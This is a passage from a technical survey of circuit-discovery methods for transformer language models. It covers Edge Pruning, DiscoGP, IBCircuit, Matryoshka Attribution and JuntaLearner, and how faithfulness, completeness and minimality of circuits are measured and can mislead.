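Self-repair can reverse the ranking of heads by importance. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how far the logit difference falls when heads take their values from the corrupted prompt. Scored alone, the backup name movers got 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14, because the backups made up for most of the loss of the primaries. The researchers then held some of the heads downstream of the patched ones at their clean values, so that they could not compensate, and averaged over many choices of which heads to hold. With this change, the primaries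 scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The backups' scores also suggest that they contribute to the logit difference even when no heads are patched.

The team calls the heads that it holds fixed "witnesses", a term from the philosophy of causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. Holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle shows that the bottle broke because of Suzy's throw.

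Witnesses help only when the backup is inactive in the normal run. In the example with max(*a*, *b*), *b* is already 1 on the clean prompt. Holding *b* at 1 keeps the output at 1 when *a* is removed, so *a* still appears to have no effect. Only removing both together shows that they matter. But testing every combination is impossible, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets.

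### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replace the search over sets with an optimisation. Normally an edge is either in the circuit or out of it, which leaves nothing for a gradient to work on. Edge Pruning gives each edge a mask value α that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With *z* and *z′* again as the earlier node's current and corrupted outputs, the later node receives

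α*z* + (1 − α)*z′*

An edge is in the circuit at α = 1, out of it at α = 0, and carries a blend at values in between. The model's weights never change. The goal is to minimize the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, while leaving at least a chosen share of the edges out of the circuit.

1. Run the corrupted prompts through the full model and save every node's output.
2. Draw a mask value for every edge and run the clean prompts with the blended inputs.
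3. Compute the loss, which is the KL divergence plus a penalty for keeping too many edges.
4. Use the gradient of the loss to update all the masks at once.
5. Repeat for 3,000 steps, then round every mask to 0 or 1.

The masks need to end up near 0 or 1, or rounding them would change the circuit's behaviour. Edge Pruning gives each edge a trainable number θ and uses it to draw the edge's mask at random. At every step it draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes *s* = sigmoid(θ + ⅔ log(*u*/(1 − *u*))), where the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then stretches *s* to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. When *u* = 0.5, the random term is zero, so an edge with θ = 3 gets *s* = 0.953, which stretches to 1.043 and gives a mask of exactly 1. At θ = −3 the mask is exactly 0, and at θ = 0 it is 0.5. Because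 the masks are random, the gradient for each edge also comes from many different combinations of other edges.

The penalty depends on a target. If *t* is the target share of removed edges and *s* is now the current share, the penalty is

λ₁(*t* − *s*) + λ₂(*t* − *s*)²

The optimisation also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂, but in the direction that raises the loss, so the penalty for missing the target grows until the circuit reaches it. The target starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 2,500 steps. Runs usually stop a little short of it, and Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set it above 1, which no circuit can reach, to get very small circuits. They also added a mask for each node, which switches off all its outgoing edges together, because the method had difficulty producing small circuits with edge masks alone.

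Joint optimisation keeps one edge in the toy OR gate and both edges in the toy AND gate. Suppose the loss is 1 minus the output, plus 0.2 times the sum of the two masks. For the OR gate, the output equals the larger mask. Raising that mask by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.08, while raising the smaller one by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.02. So the larger mask climbs to 1 and the smaller one falls to 0. For the AND gate, the output equals the smaller mask. The masks therefore move towards each other and then climb together, since raising both by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.06.

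Like ACDC, Edge Pruning thus keeps both branches of an AND gate and one branch of an OR gate. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer, where the masks' starting values determined which OR branch survived. Selecting edges jointly keeps the circuit from losing both branches of an OR gate, but it does not make the circuit complete.

### How well Edge Pruning works

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. Every circuit in the table leaves out about 96.6% of the edges, and the times are for one H100 GPU.

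| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so ACDC's circuit was worse than chance and EAP's was far worse. Edge Pruning's running time hardly depends on the number of examples because it always takes 3,000 steps of 32 examples each. With 200 examples, it took 46 minutes, while ACDC took more than five hours.

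The advantage was smaller on simple tasks. With a single IOI template, or when the task was to choose between "he" and "she", all three methods did about equally well unless the circuits were very small. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges and is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They looked for one circuit using prompts with an instruction, and another using "few-shot" prompts with three solved examples instead.

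| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit had less than 0.04% of the model's edges but came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find it. However, the instruction circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of prompts, and the few-shot circuit on 91.25%, so the circuits were right on some prompts where the model was wrong, and vice versa.

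Each node receives its own blend of earlier outputs, so the program needs more memory to store every output separately instead of keeping one running sum as an ordinary transformer does. Each CodeLlama run used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours, or about 1,120 GPU-hours for one circuit on one task. A user would have to run the circuit in place of the full model a great many times to save that much computation.

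### Changing the masks

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiscoGP, which masks individual weights as well as edges. DiscoGP replaces everything it removes with zeros, because Yu and colleagues argue that patched activations still leak information about the prompt. A DiscoGP circuit therefore runs without a corrupted prompt.

Its loss has three parts. The first rewards the circuit for giving the same answer as the full model. The second rewards the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, for giving every possible answer the same probability. The third penalises the number of weights and edges kept. The second part addresses the OR problem. If the circuit contained only one branch of max(*a*, *b*), the rest of the model would still produce the output through the other branch, and the loss would stay high until the circuit contained both.

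On IOI, DiscoGP kept 1.79% of GPT-2 small's weights and 2.03% of its edges. This circuit predicted the right name on every test prompt, while the rest of the model was right 49.2% of the time, which is about chance. An ACDC circuit with 2.45% of the edges scored 51.6%, but the comparison is hardly fair because ACDC's search replaced the missing edges with corrupted activations, while the test replaced them with zeros.

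*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) blends each activation with random noise instead of using a corrupted prompt, because a good corrupted prompt takes work to design for every new task. The noise has the same average and spread as the activation over a batch of prompts. The loss combines the KL divergence with a penalty on the amount of information that gets through the noise, an idea known in information theory as the information bottleneck. The method drops components that can tolerate heavy noise and keeps those that need a clean signal as the circuit.

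Noise also destroys the sentence structure, which a corrupted IOI prompt preserves, so IBCircuit should keep some of the components that use this structure and that ordinary patching misses.

The method had mixed results in GPT-2 small. When choosing edges, it beat ACDC and EAP on both IOI and Greater-Than. When choosing attention heads, it did well on IOI with few heads, but ACDC found better small circuits on Greater-Than. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for their method because it has many correct answers. Their search doesn't use corrupted prompts, but they still used them to test the circuits.

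*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) aims to speed up the optimisation. It first runs EAP with a low threshold to discard the least promising edges, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 94% of the edges removed, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The circuits were almost equally good, with a KL divergence of 0.188 for the hybrid and 0.190 for Edge Pruning.

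The order of the two steps matters. At high sparsity, EAP drops some S-inhibition heads, which get low scores because they act through the name movers. The hybrid kept all four because the low threshold in the first step left them in for the second. It could still fail on an OR gate like the one above, where EAP scores both edges at exactly zero, so any threshold above zero would remove them. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and model, so it is uncertain how often that happens.

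### Learning a ranking with Matryoshka Attribution

Edge Pruning needs a separate run for each circuit size. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead learns one score per component, and these scores give a circuit of any size. At each training step, the method draws a random size *k*, adds the same constant to every score, and applies a sigmoid to get the masks. It chooses the constant so that the masks sum to *k*.

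Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For *k* = 1, the constant is about −1.11 and the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For *k* = 2, the constant is 1.11 and the masks are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The order never changes and every mask grows with *k*, so each larger circuit contains the smaller ones. Fixing the total also removes the need for a sparsity penalty, which is often hard to tune.

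Matryoshka Attribution took first place on the leaderboard of the MIB benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes, where 1 means the same logit difference as the full model. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model does, because the training maximises the logit difference instead of matching it to the model's. The size of the lead is therefore a misleading guide to how well the circuits can substitute for the model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and gives little weight to small circuits. They found that older mask methods trained at one fixed size also scored well on it while doing poorly at small sizes.

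### JuntaLearner

JuntaLearner, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, corrupts a candidate set of components and measures how much this damages the model's behavior, whereas Edge Pruning and Matryoshka Attribution corrupt everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behavior remains. In JuntaLearner's main experiments, the candidates are attention heads.

1. Give every head a trainable number, starting at zero.
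2. Add random noise to these numbers and take the *k* heads with the highest totals as a set. Draw several sets this way.
3. For each set, optionally choose some of the heads downstream of it as witnesses.
4. Run the clean prompts with the set at its corrupted values and the witnesses at their clean values. Everything else recomputes as usual. The set's score is the drop in logit difference.
5. Use the gradient of the average score to update the numbers, so that heads in damaging sets become more likely to appear again.
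6. When the leading heads stop changing, reduce *k* and continue.
7. Rank the heads by their gradients added up over the whole run, after limiting the influence of any single step.

For GPT-2 small, *k* falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and then 1. Large sets reveal effects that appear only when several heads are removed together, and small sets help separate the heads that matter from those that were only in the same sets. In the OR example, a set with both branches scores 1 and a set with either alone scores 0, so training can detect these branches only if it uses sets of more than one head.

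Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B). They averaged scores over circuit sizes, giving small circuits more weight and counting any value above 1 as 1. "Damage" is the share of the behaviour lost after corrupting the circuit. "Retention" is the share left after corrupting all the other heads. "Specificity" is the damage to the task minus the average damage to other tasks.

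| Method | Damage | Retention | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats EAP-IG, even when EAP-IG ranks heads by signed score, as it does here, which worked better than ranking them by the size of the score. It also beats Matryoshka Attribution on damage and specificity. But with one setting per model, it is barely ahead of patching each head separately, and the team chose those settings by their scores on the same tasks. The tuned version leads by more because it uses the best of many settings for each task and measure. So interactions between heads changed the average result only slightly on these tasks.

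In practice, much of the benefit is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head took 97 minutes. But on the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than patching.

The witnesses helped less than the example of the backup heads would suggest. The best setting for each of the three models used no witnesses. Holding all eligible heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. This may be because the tests let every remaining head recompute, so rankings score better if they work when self-repair occurs. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three scores on all three models.

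Retention matters most when a circuit is used as a substitute, because the circuit has to work without the rest of the model. On retention, Matryoshka Attribution beat JuntaLearner's standard setting in eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and its worst result was 0.42, compared with JuntaLearner's 0.32. On MIB, its circuits also recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes, but they then overshot the full model's logit difference by a wide margin. On a measure of closeness to that difference, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution 1.0, against a perfect total of 12 over twelve tests.

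### Circuits the model does not use

An optimiser that can adjust thousands of masks may select edges that give the right output by a route the full model does not rely on. Suppose three edges carry *a*, *c* and *d*, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is *a* + *c* − *d*. The same earlier component produces *c* and *d*, which always cancel, so the full model's output depends only on *a*. On the clean prompt, the full model gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A circuit that keeps only the *a* edge also gives 1, as does one that keeps only the *c* edge. Both circuits match the full model and have one edge each, so the optimiser could select either.

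Changing the component that produces *c* and *d* affects the two circuits differently. The full model's output stays the same, but the output of the circuit with only *c* changes. Testing edges one at a time would not reveal the problem, because patching *c* alone lowers the output to 0 in both the circuit and the full model.

Bhaskar and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. Some of their evidence makes this less worrying. The weights stay fixed, so the masks can only select among existing connections. Masks trained on 200 IOI prompts worked on 36,084 others, so they had not just memorised answers. Edge Pruning also exactly recovered the known circuits of two small transformers compiled from written programs. However, these had only two or three layers and probably far less redundancy than a trained language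 model.

Their test with different random starting points is harder to interpret. Twelve runs on each of three tasks gave circuits of about the same size and faithfulness, but any two circuits for a task typically had an overlap of 0.5 to 0.7 (edges in both divided by edges in either). At 0.6, two circuits of 1,000 edges would share 750. The other edges could be interchangeable branches of OR gates, all of which the model uses, or accidental combinations like the circuit with only *c*. Measuring faithfulness doesn't show which. Bhaskar and colleagues advise checking any insight from a circuit on the full model, but someone who uses the circuit to avoid running the full model can make that check only occasionally.

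## Measuring whether a circuit reproduces the model's output

Researchers have scored the circuits described so far on several measures, including the logit difference the circuit keeps, the KL divergence between its output and the full model's, and the share of prompts it gets right. A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on another. Its score also depends on what replaces the parts of the model outside the circuit and on how the researcher averages over prompts, so a figure such as Wang and colleagues' 87% means little without those details.

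### Four measures

Hanna and colleagues compute normalised faithfulness with the same formula as for activation patching:

(*m* − *b′*) / (*b* − *b′*)

Here *m* is the circuit's score on the task's metric, *b* is the full model's score on the clean prompts, and *b′* is its score on the corrupted ones. Suppose the metric is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the full model scores 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Three heads produce the clean score by contributing 3, 1 and −1.

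| Heads in the circuit | *m* | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| −1 alone | −1 | −0.33 |

A circuit scores above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in the IOI circuit. It scores below 0 if it favours the wrong answer more than the corrupted run does. A circuit can also score exactly 1 with parts missing. For example, the head that contributes 3 scores 1 on its own because the other two heads cancel out.

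The score also depends on the corrupted prompt. If the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, *b′* is near 0, and a circuit that doesn't distinguish the two names scores 0. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names instead, *b′* is about −3, and the same circuit scores 0.5.

KL divergence takes every token into account. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with these probabilities:

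| Token | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| "John" | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "the" | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The full model and the circuit both assign "Mary" seven times the probability of "John", so their logit differences are equal and the circuit's faithfulness is 1. But the KL divergence is 0.7 log 2 + 0.1 log 2 + 0.2 log(1/3), or about 0.33, because the probability of "the" is 0.2 in the full model and 0.6 in the circuit.

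The other two measures count answers. Answer agreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including the model's mistakes. Task accuracy is the share on which the circuit gives the correct answer. Both depend on which answers are allowed. In the example, the circuit is right if it has to choose between the two names, but wrong if it can choose any token. The two measures can also differ. If the model and the circuit each get 80 of 100 two-way choices right, they may agree on anywhere from 60 to all 100.

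Yu and colleagues argue for measuring task accuracy. They object that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalises a circuit for differences irrelevant to the task, and that logit differences don't reflect how people use language models, because people use probabilities. The second objection is weak, since the difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log probabilities. How much the first matters depends on what the circuit is for. A circuit that only has to choose between two names doesn't need to match the model's probability for "the", but one that generates text in place of the model does. Accuracy, however, doesn't detect damage too small to change the answer.

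### Errors that cancel out

The faithfulness of circuits found in practice can be far below or far above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards one structure and then turn out to have another. "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long". "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma or with "was". The metric compares the model's scores for the two continuations.

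Hanna and Mueller's circuits in Pythia-70M consist of features, which a separate network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model's activations. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the subject of a clause. The circuit for sentences like the one about the guitarist had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20, while the circuit for sentences like the one about the politician had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. They think the second circuit overshot because it lacked many of the features that favour the comma, which would have weakened the preference for "was". When they added more features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, and it took many hundreds of features to get close.

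The extreme score may also be partly due to averaging, since it is the mean of a separate ratio for each sentence. If ablating every feature barely changes the model's preference on a sentence, the denominator of that sentence's ratio is close to zero and the ratio can be very large.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the logit differences before dividing, but errors on different prompts can then cancel. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the circuit appears to recover 100% of the model's logit difference. It recovers 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, and the mean of those ratios is 187.5%.

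In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found both problems in the IOI circuit. Averaging the ratios for individual prompts gave a substantially higher score than Wang and colleagues' method. Scores for the middle half of the prompts varied by up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also did consistently better when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave…", than when it came second. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

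KL divergence and answer agreement both compare the circuit with the model on each prompt. KL divergence is never negative, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts can't cancel out in the average.

### One score for many circuit sizes

Most methods for finding circuits rank the model's edges, so they can produce a circuit of any size. The MIB benchmark compares methods by measuring normalised faithfulness at fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports both summaries for a competition based on the benchmark.

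The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. Suppose another method's circuits have a faithfulness of 3 at every size up to 50%, and the curve then falls steadily to 1 at the full model. This method has a CPR of about 2.5 and a CMD of about 1.5, so it has a better CPR but a worse CMD than the first. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. CMD is also the better measure of whether a circuit can stand in for the model, since a substitute should not exaggerate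 the model's preferences.

The table shows the lowest CMD that Arad and colleagues report for each task among methods that score edges. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though not every model appears on every task.

| Task | Lowest CMD for each model | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.00 | 0.75 |
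| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Easy school science questions | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Hard school science questions | 0.18 | 0.74 |

No method was best in every case. EAP and EAP-IG had some of the lowest scores, as did a competition entry that discarded edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples of prompts. Another entry, which averaged the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43.

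A CMD score as low as 0.01 or 0.02 doesn't show that a small circuit works, because MIB measures circuit size on a linear scale. Circuits with more than half the edges account for about half of the total area, and circuits with less than 1% account for less than a hundredth of it. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and then matched the model perfectly from 2% onwards, its CMD would still be only 0.014.

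CPR has the same problem and also rewards overshoot. When Arora and colleagues released Matryoshka Attribution in September 2026, it led the leaderboard on CPR, beating the runner-up by 46% to 343% on each combination of model and task. But it does very badly on CMD. For circuits made of whole components instead of edges, the totals in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison correspond to an average CMD of 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. A random ranking would get roughly 0.75, so by this measure Matryoshka Attribution is further from the full model than a random ranking.

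Two newer summaries average over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1% to 1% of the model counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. Arora and colleagues' "compactness" averages the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' "circuit recognition score" averages faithfulness, counting anything above 1 as 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much the choice of summary matters by comparing two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In the first, even the smallest circuits recover the behaviour. In the second, faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the heads, then rises above 1. The second curve scores slightly better on both CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and CMD (0.05 to 0.06), but the first scores clearly better on the circuit recognition score (0.76 to 0.59).

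None of these four summaries both gives weight to small circuits and penalises overshoot. Someone looking for a small substitute would want one that does both.

### How the ablation changes the score

All these measures require the researcher to disable the rest of the model, and there are many ways to do that. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to remove nodes, edges or whole paths
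- what to put in their place
- whether to do so at every position in the text or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by setting the attention heads outside it to their average output, which gave a score of 87%. A later study started from this test and changed one part of it at a time.

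| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Remove heads at every position the circuit doesn't specify → remove without regard to position | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads joined by particular connections, or edges, but tested it by removing whole heads, which leaves every edge between the remaining heads in place. Removing the edges outside the circuit tests their description more directly. The circuit then favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the original study. Miller and colleagues found that scores were similarly sensitive to the choice of test for a circuit that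 completes Python documentation and one that recalls which sport an athlete plays.

They argue that some of these differences are more than measurement error, because "the ablation partly determines the task". Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a written program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries information from the input to an attention head, but the head uses only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing this edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so by this test the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Replacing it with zeros destroys the information about position, so by this second test the edge does belong. Both results are valid, and which one to use depends on whether the researcher counts working out the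 positions as part of the task.

Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods that use resampling, but they took the circuit for zero ablation as the correct answer, and the methods did not fully recover it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit for resampling instead. All three recovered it perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to IOI. When the ablated activations are set to zero, the circuit has to determine both that a name comes next and which name it is. When they are replaced with averages over similar sentences, the context already implies a name, so the circuit only has to predict which one. But this reasoning doesn't justify every difference in the table. For example, averaging over more prompts makes the average less noisy without changing the circuit's task. Miller and colleagues also say that if a circuit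 is defined as a set of edges, the test should remove edges.

### Running a circuit without patched activations

Yu and colleagues reject patching as a test. They say that a circuit should work in isolation, with everything outside it set to zero, and that circuits found by patching often perform no better than chance when tested this way. The table gives their accuracy results for GPT-2 small and, in brackets, the share of edges each circuit keeps. The DiscoGP circuits in the table come from a version that, like ACDC, removes only edges and leaves the weights unchanged.

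| Task | ACDC | DiscoGP, edges only |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 85.2% (3.02%) | 95.5% (2.87%) |
| IOI | 51.6% (2.45%) | 100% (2.97%) |
| Factual questions | 0.1% (2.55%) | 96.6% (3.15%) |

ACDC's circuits failed on two of the three tasks but still did fairly well on agreement.

To explain the failures, Yu and colleagues compared the activations on clean and corrupted prompts. On IOI, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For an unrelated sentence, it was 0.597. They take this difference as evidence that patched activations leak information about the prompt.

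One reply is that patching is meant to work this way. A corrupted prompt keeps everything except the information the answer depends on, so most of each activation should stay the same. A circuit with no edges gives the full model's output on the corrupted prompt, so the patched activations alone can't produce the right name, however similar they are to the clean ones. They supply the context, and the circuit explains what the model does with the difference between the two prompts. Running the circuit with zeros removes that context, so it tests a claim that was never part of ACDC.

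This reply supports treating ACDC's circuits as explanations, but the circuits still can't be used alone. Yu and colleagues' test is the relevant one for a smaller network with the other parts deleted. Their results show that small circuits can pass it, at least on these tasks, if the search uses zeros from the beginning. ACDC's search neither used zeros nor optimised all the edges together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to DiscoGP's advantage.

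### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the better circuit gets the higher score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of circuits of the same size for the same task. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by its KL divergence from the full model, replacing signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, averages or zeros. They then measured answer agreement on 100 different prompts, always using activations from other prompts as the replacements. For Greater-Than, they instead counted any later year as correct. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better KL score had lower agreement.

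The researchers made some of the circuits without a search method. They took a published circuit or the known circuit of an artificial model, removed some components and added the same number of others. Even for these circuits, KL divergence misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs on four tasks in ordinary pretrained models when the missing signals were replaced with signals from other prompts. Using zeros instead raised the share of misranked pairs on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%.

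Other circuits came from up to 30 runs per task of each of four methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges. The table covers the same four tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation and predicting the letters of acronyms. Each comparison pairs two circuits from the same method. The loss is the average difference in agreement, in percentage points, over the misranked pairs only.

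| Method | Misranked, other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The largest loss, 11.75 points, is for Edge-SP circuits on these four tasks, scored by KL divergence with zeros. It covers only the 42.9% of pairs that this score misranked. If the other pairs are counted as zero loss, the average falls to about 5 points. With activations from other prompts instead of zeros, that average is 0.2 to 0.3 points for each of the four methods. Edge-SP's circuits for acronyms averaged only 33% agreement, compared with 83% to 86% for the other methods, which may have left more room for large losses.

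Miller and colleagues' argument implies that the results with zeros are also not a fair test of faithfulness. The KL score measures how well a circuit works with zeros as the replacement values, while the agreement score measures how well it works with activations from other prompts. A circuit could therefore do better on one and worse on the other without either measurement being wrong. Someone choosing a substitute should test it with the same replacement values it will have in use.

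Tests with activations from other prompts don't have this mismatch, but KL divergence still misranks about one pair in five there. Some of this is expected because KL divergence and agreement measure different things. A circuit can have probabilities closer to the model's and still give a different answer on a few prompts where two answers are nearly tied. Losses of one or two points are also small for a test on 100 prompts. But changing the measure didn't solve the problem, since logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and probability difference 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence.

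Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the replaced signals, which give the remaining components inputs unlike those they receive in the full model. A circuit may score well because it handles these unusual inputs, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well. To test this, the team selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the missing signals to their values in the full model, without changing the circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. Because they tried up to 50 sets per case, this shows that the replaced signals can cause misranking, but not that restoring an arbitrary set would fix it. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the signal groups was enough, typically the missing inputs to a single component.

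## Completeness, minimality and multiple circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can match the model's output and still leave out parts that the model uses, or include parts that do nothing. Completeness is the criterion for the first fault, and minimality for the second. Even a circuit that does well on both may not be the only one, because researchers have found several working circuits for the same task in the same model that share hardly any edges.

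### Two definitions

Wang and colleagues define both criteria by removing sets of nodes. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit and *F* the average logit difference, and write *C*∖*K* for the circuit without the nodes in a set *K*. A circuit is complete if, for every set *K* of its nodes, the gap

|*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)|

is small. The circuit and the model therefore have to stay alike when both lose the same nodes. Faithfulness covers only the case in which *K* is empty.

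A circuit is minimal if, for each of its nodes *v*, there is some set *K* of other nodes in the circuit for which

|*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)|

is large. The definition includes *K* because a node with a backup may matter only once the backup has gone.

A faithful circuit can fail both criteria. In the OR example, where the metric is max(*a*, *b*), one such circuit contains *a* and a third edge, *c*, which has no effect on the output. The circuit gives 1, as the model does. Removing *a* from both leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at 1, so the circuit is incomplete. Removing *c* never changes anything, so the circuit isn't minimal. A circuit of *a* and *b* meets both criteria.

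The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they added heads to a set one at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. Every head passed their minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

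A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. Yet removing random sets of the simpler circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model was enough to show that the circuit was incomplete. Someone choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness would have picked the less complete one.

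### Removing the whole circuit

Chen and colleagues, who described the AND and OR gates, follow earlier work in avoiding samples of *K*, since a small sample can give an unreliable estimate. They remove the whole circuit at once and measure how far the model's output changes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns this kind of test into a score:

(model without the circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

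Each term is the value of the task's metric. A perfect circuit scores 0, because removing it does as much harm as ablating everything. A circuit with only one branch of an OR gate scores 1. This test takes much less compute than checking Wang and colleagues' definition, but it is weaker because it covers only one choice of *K*.

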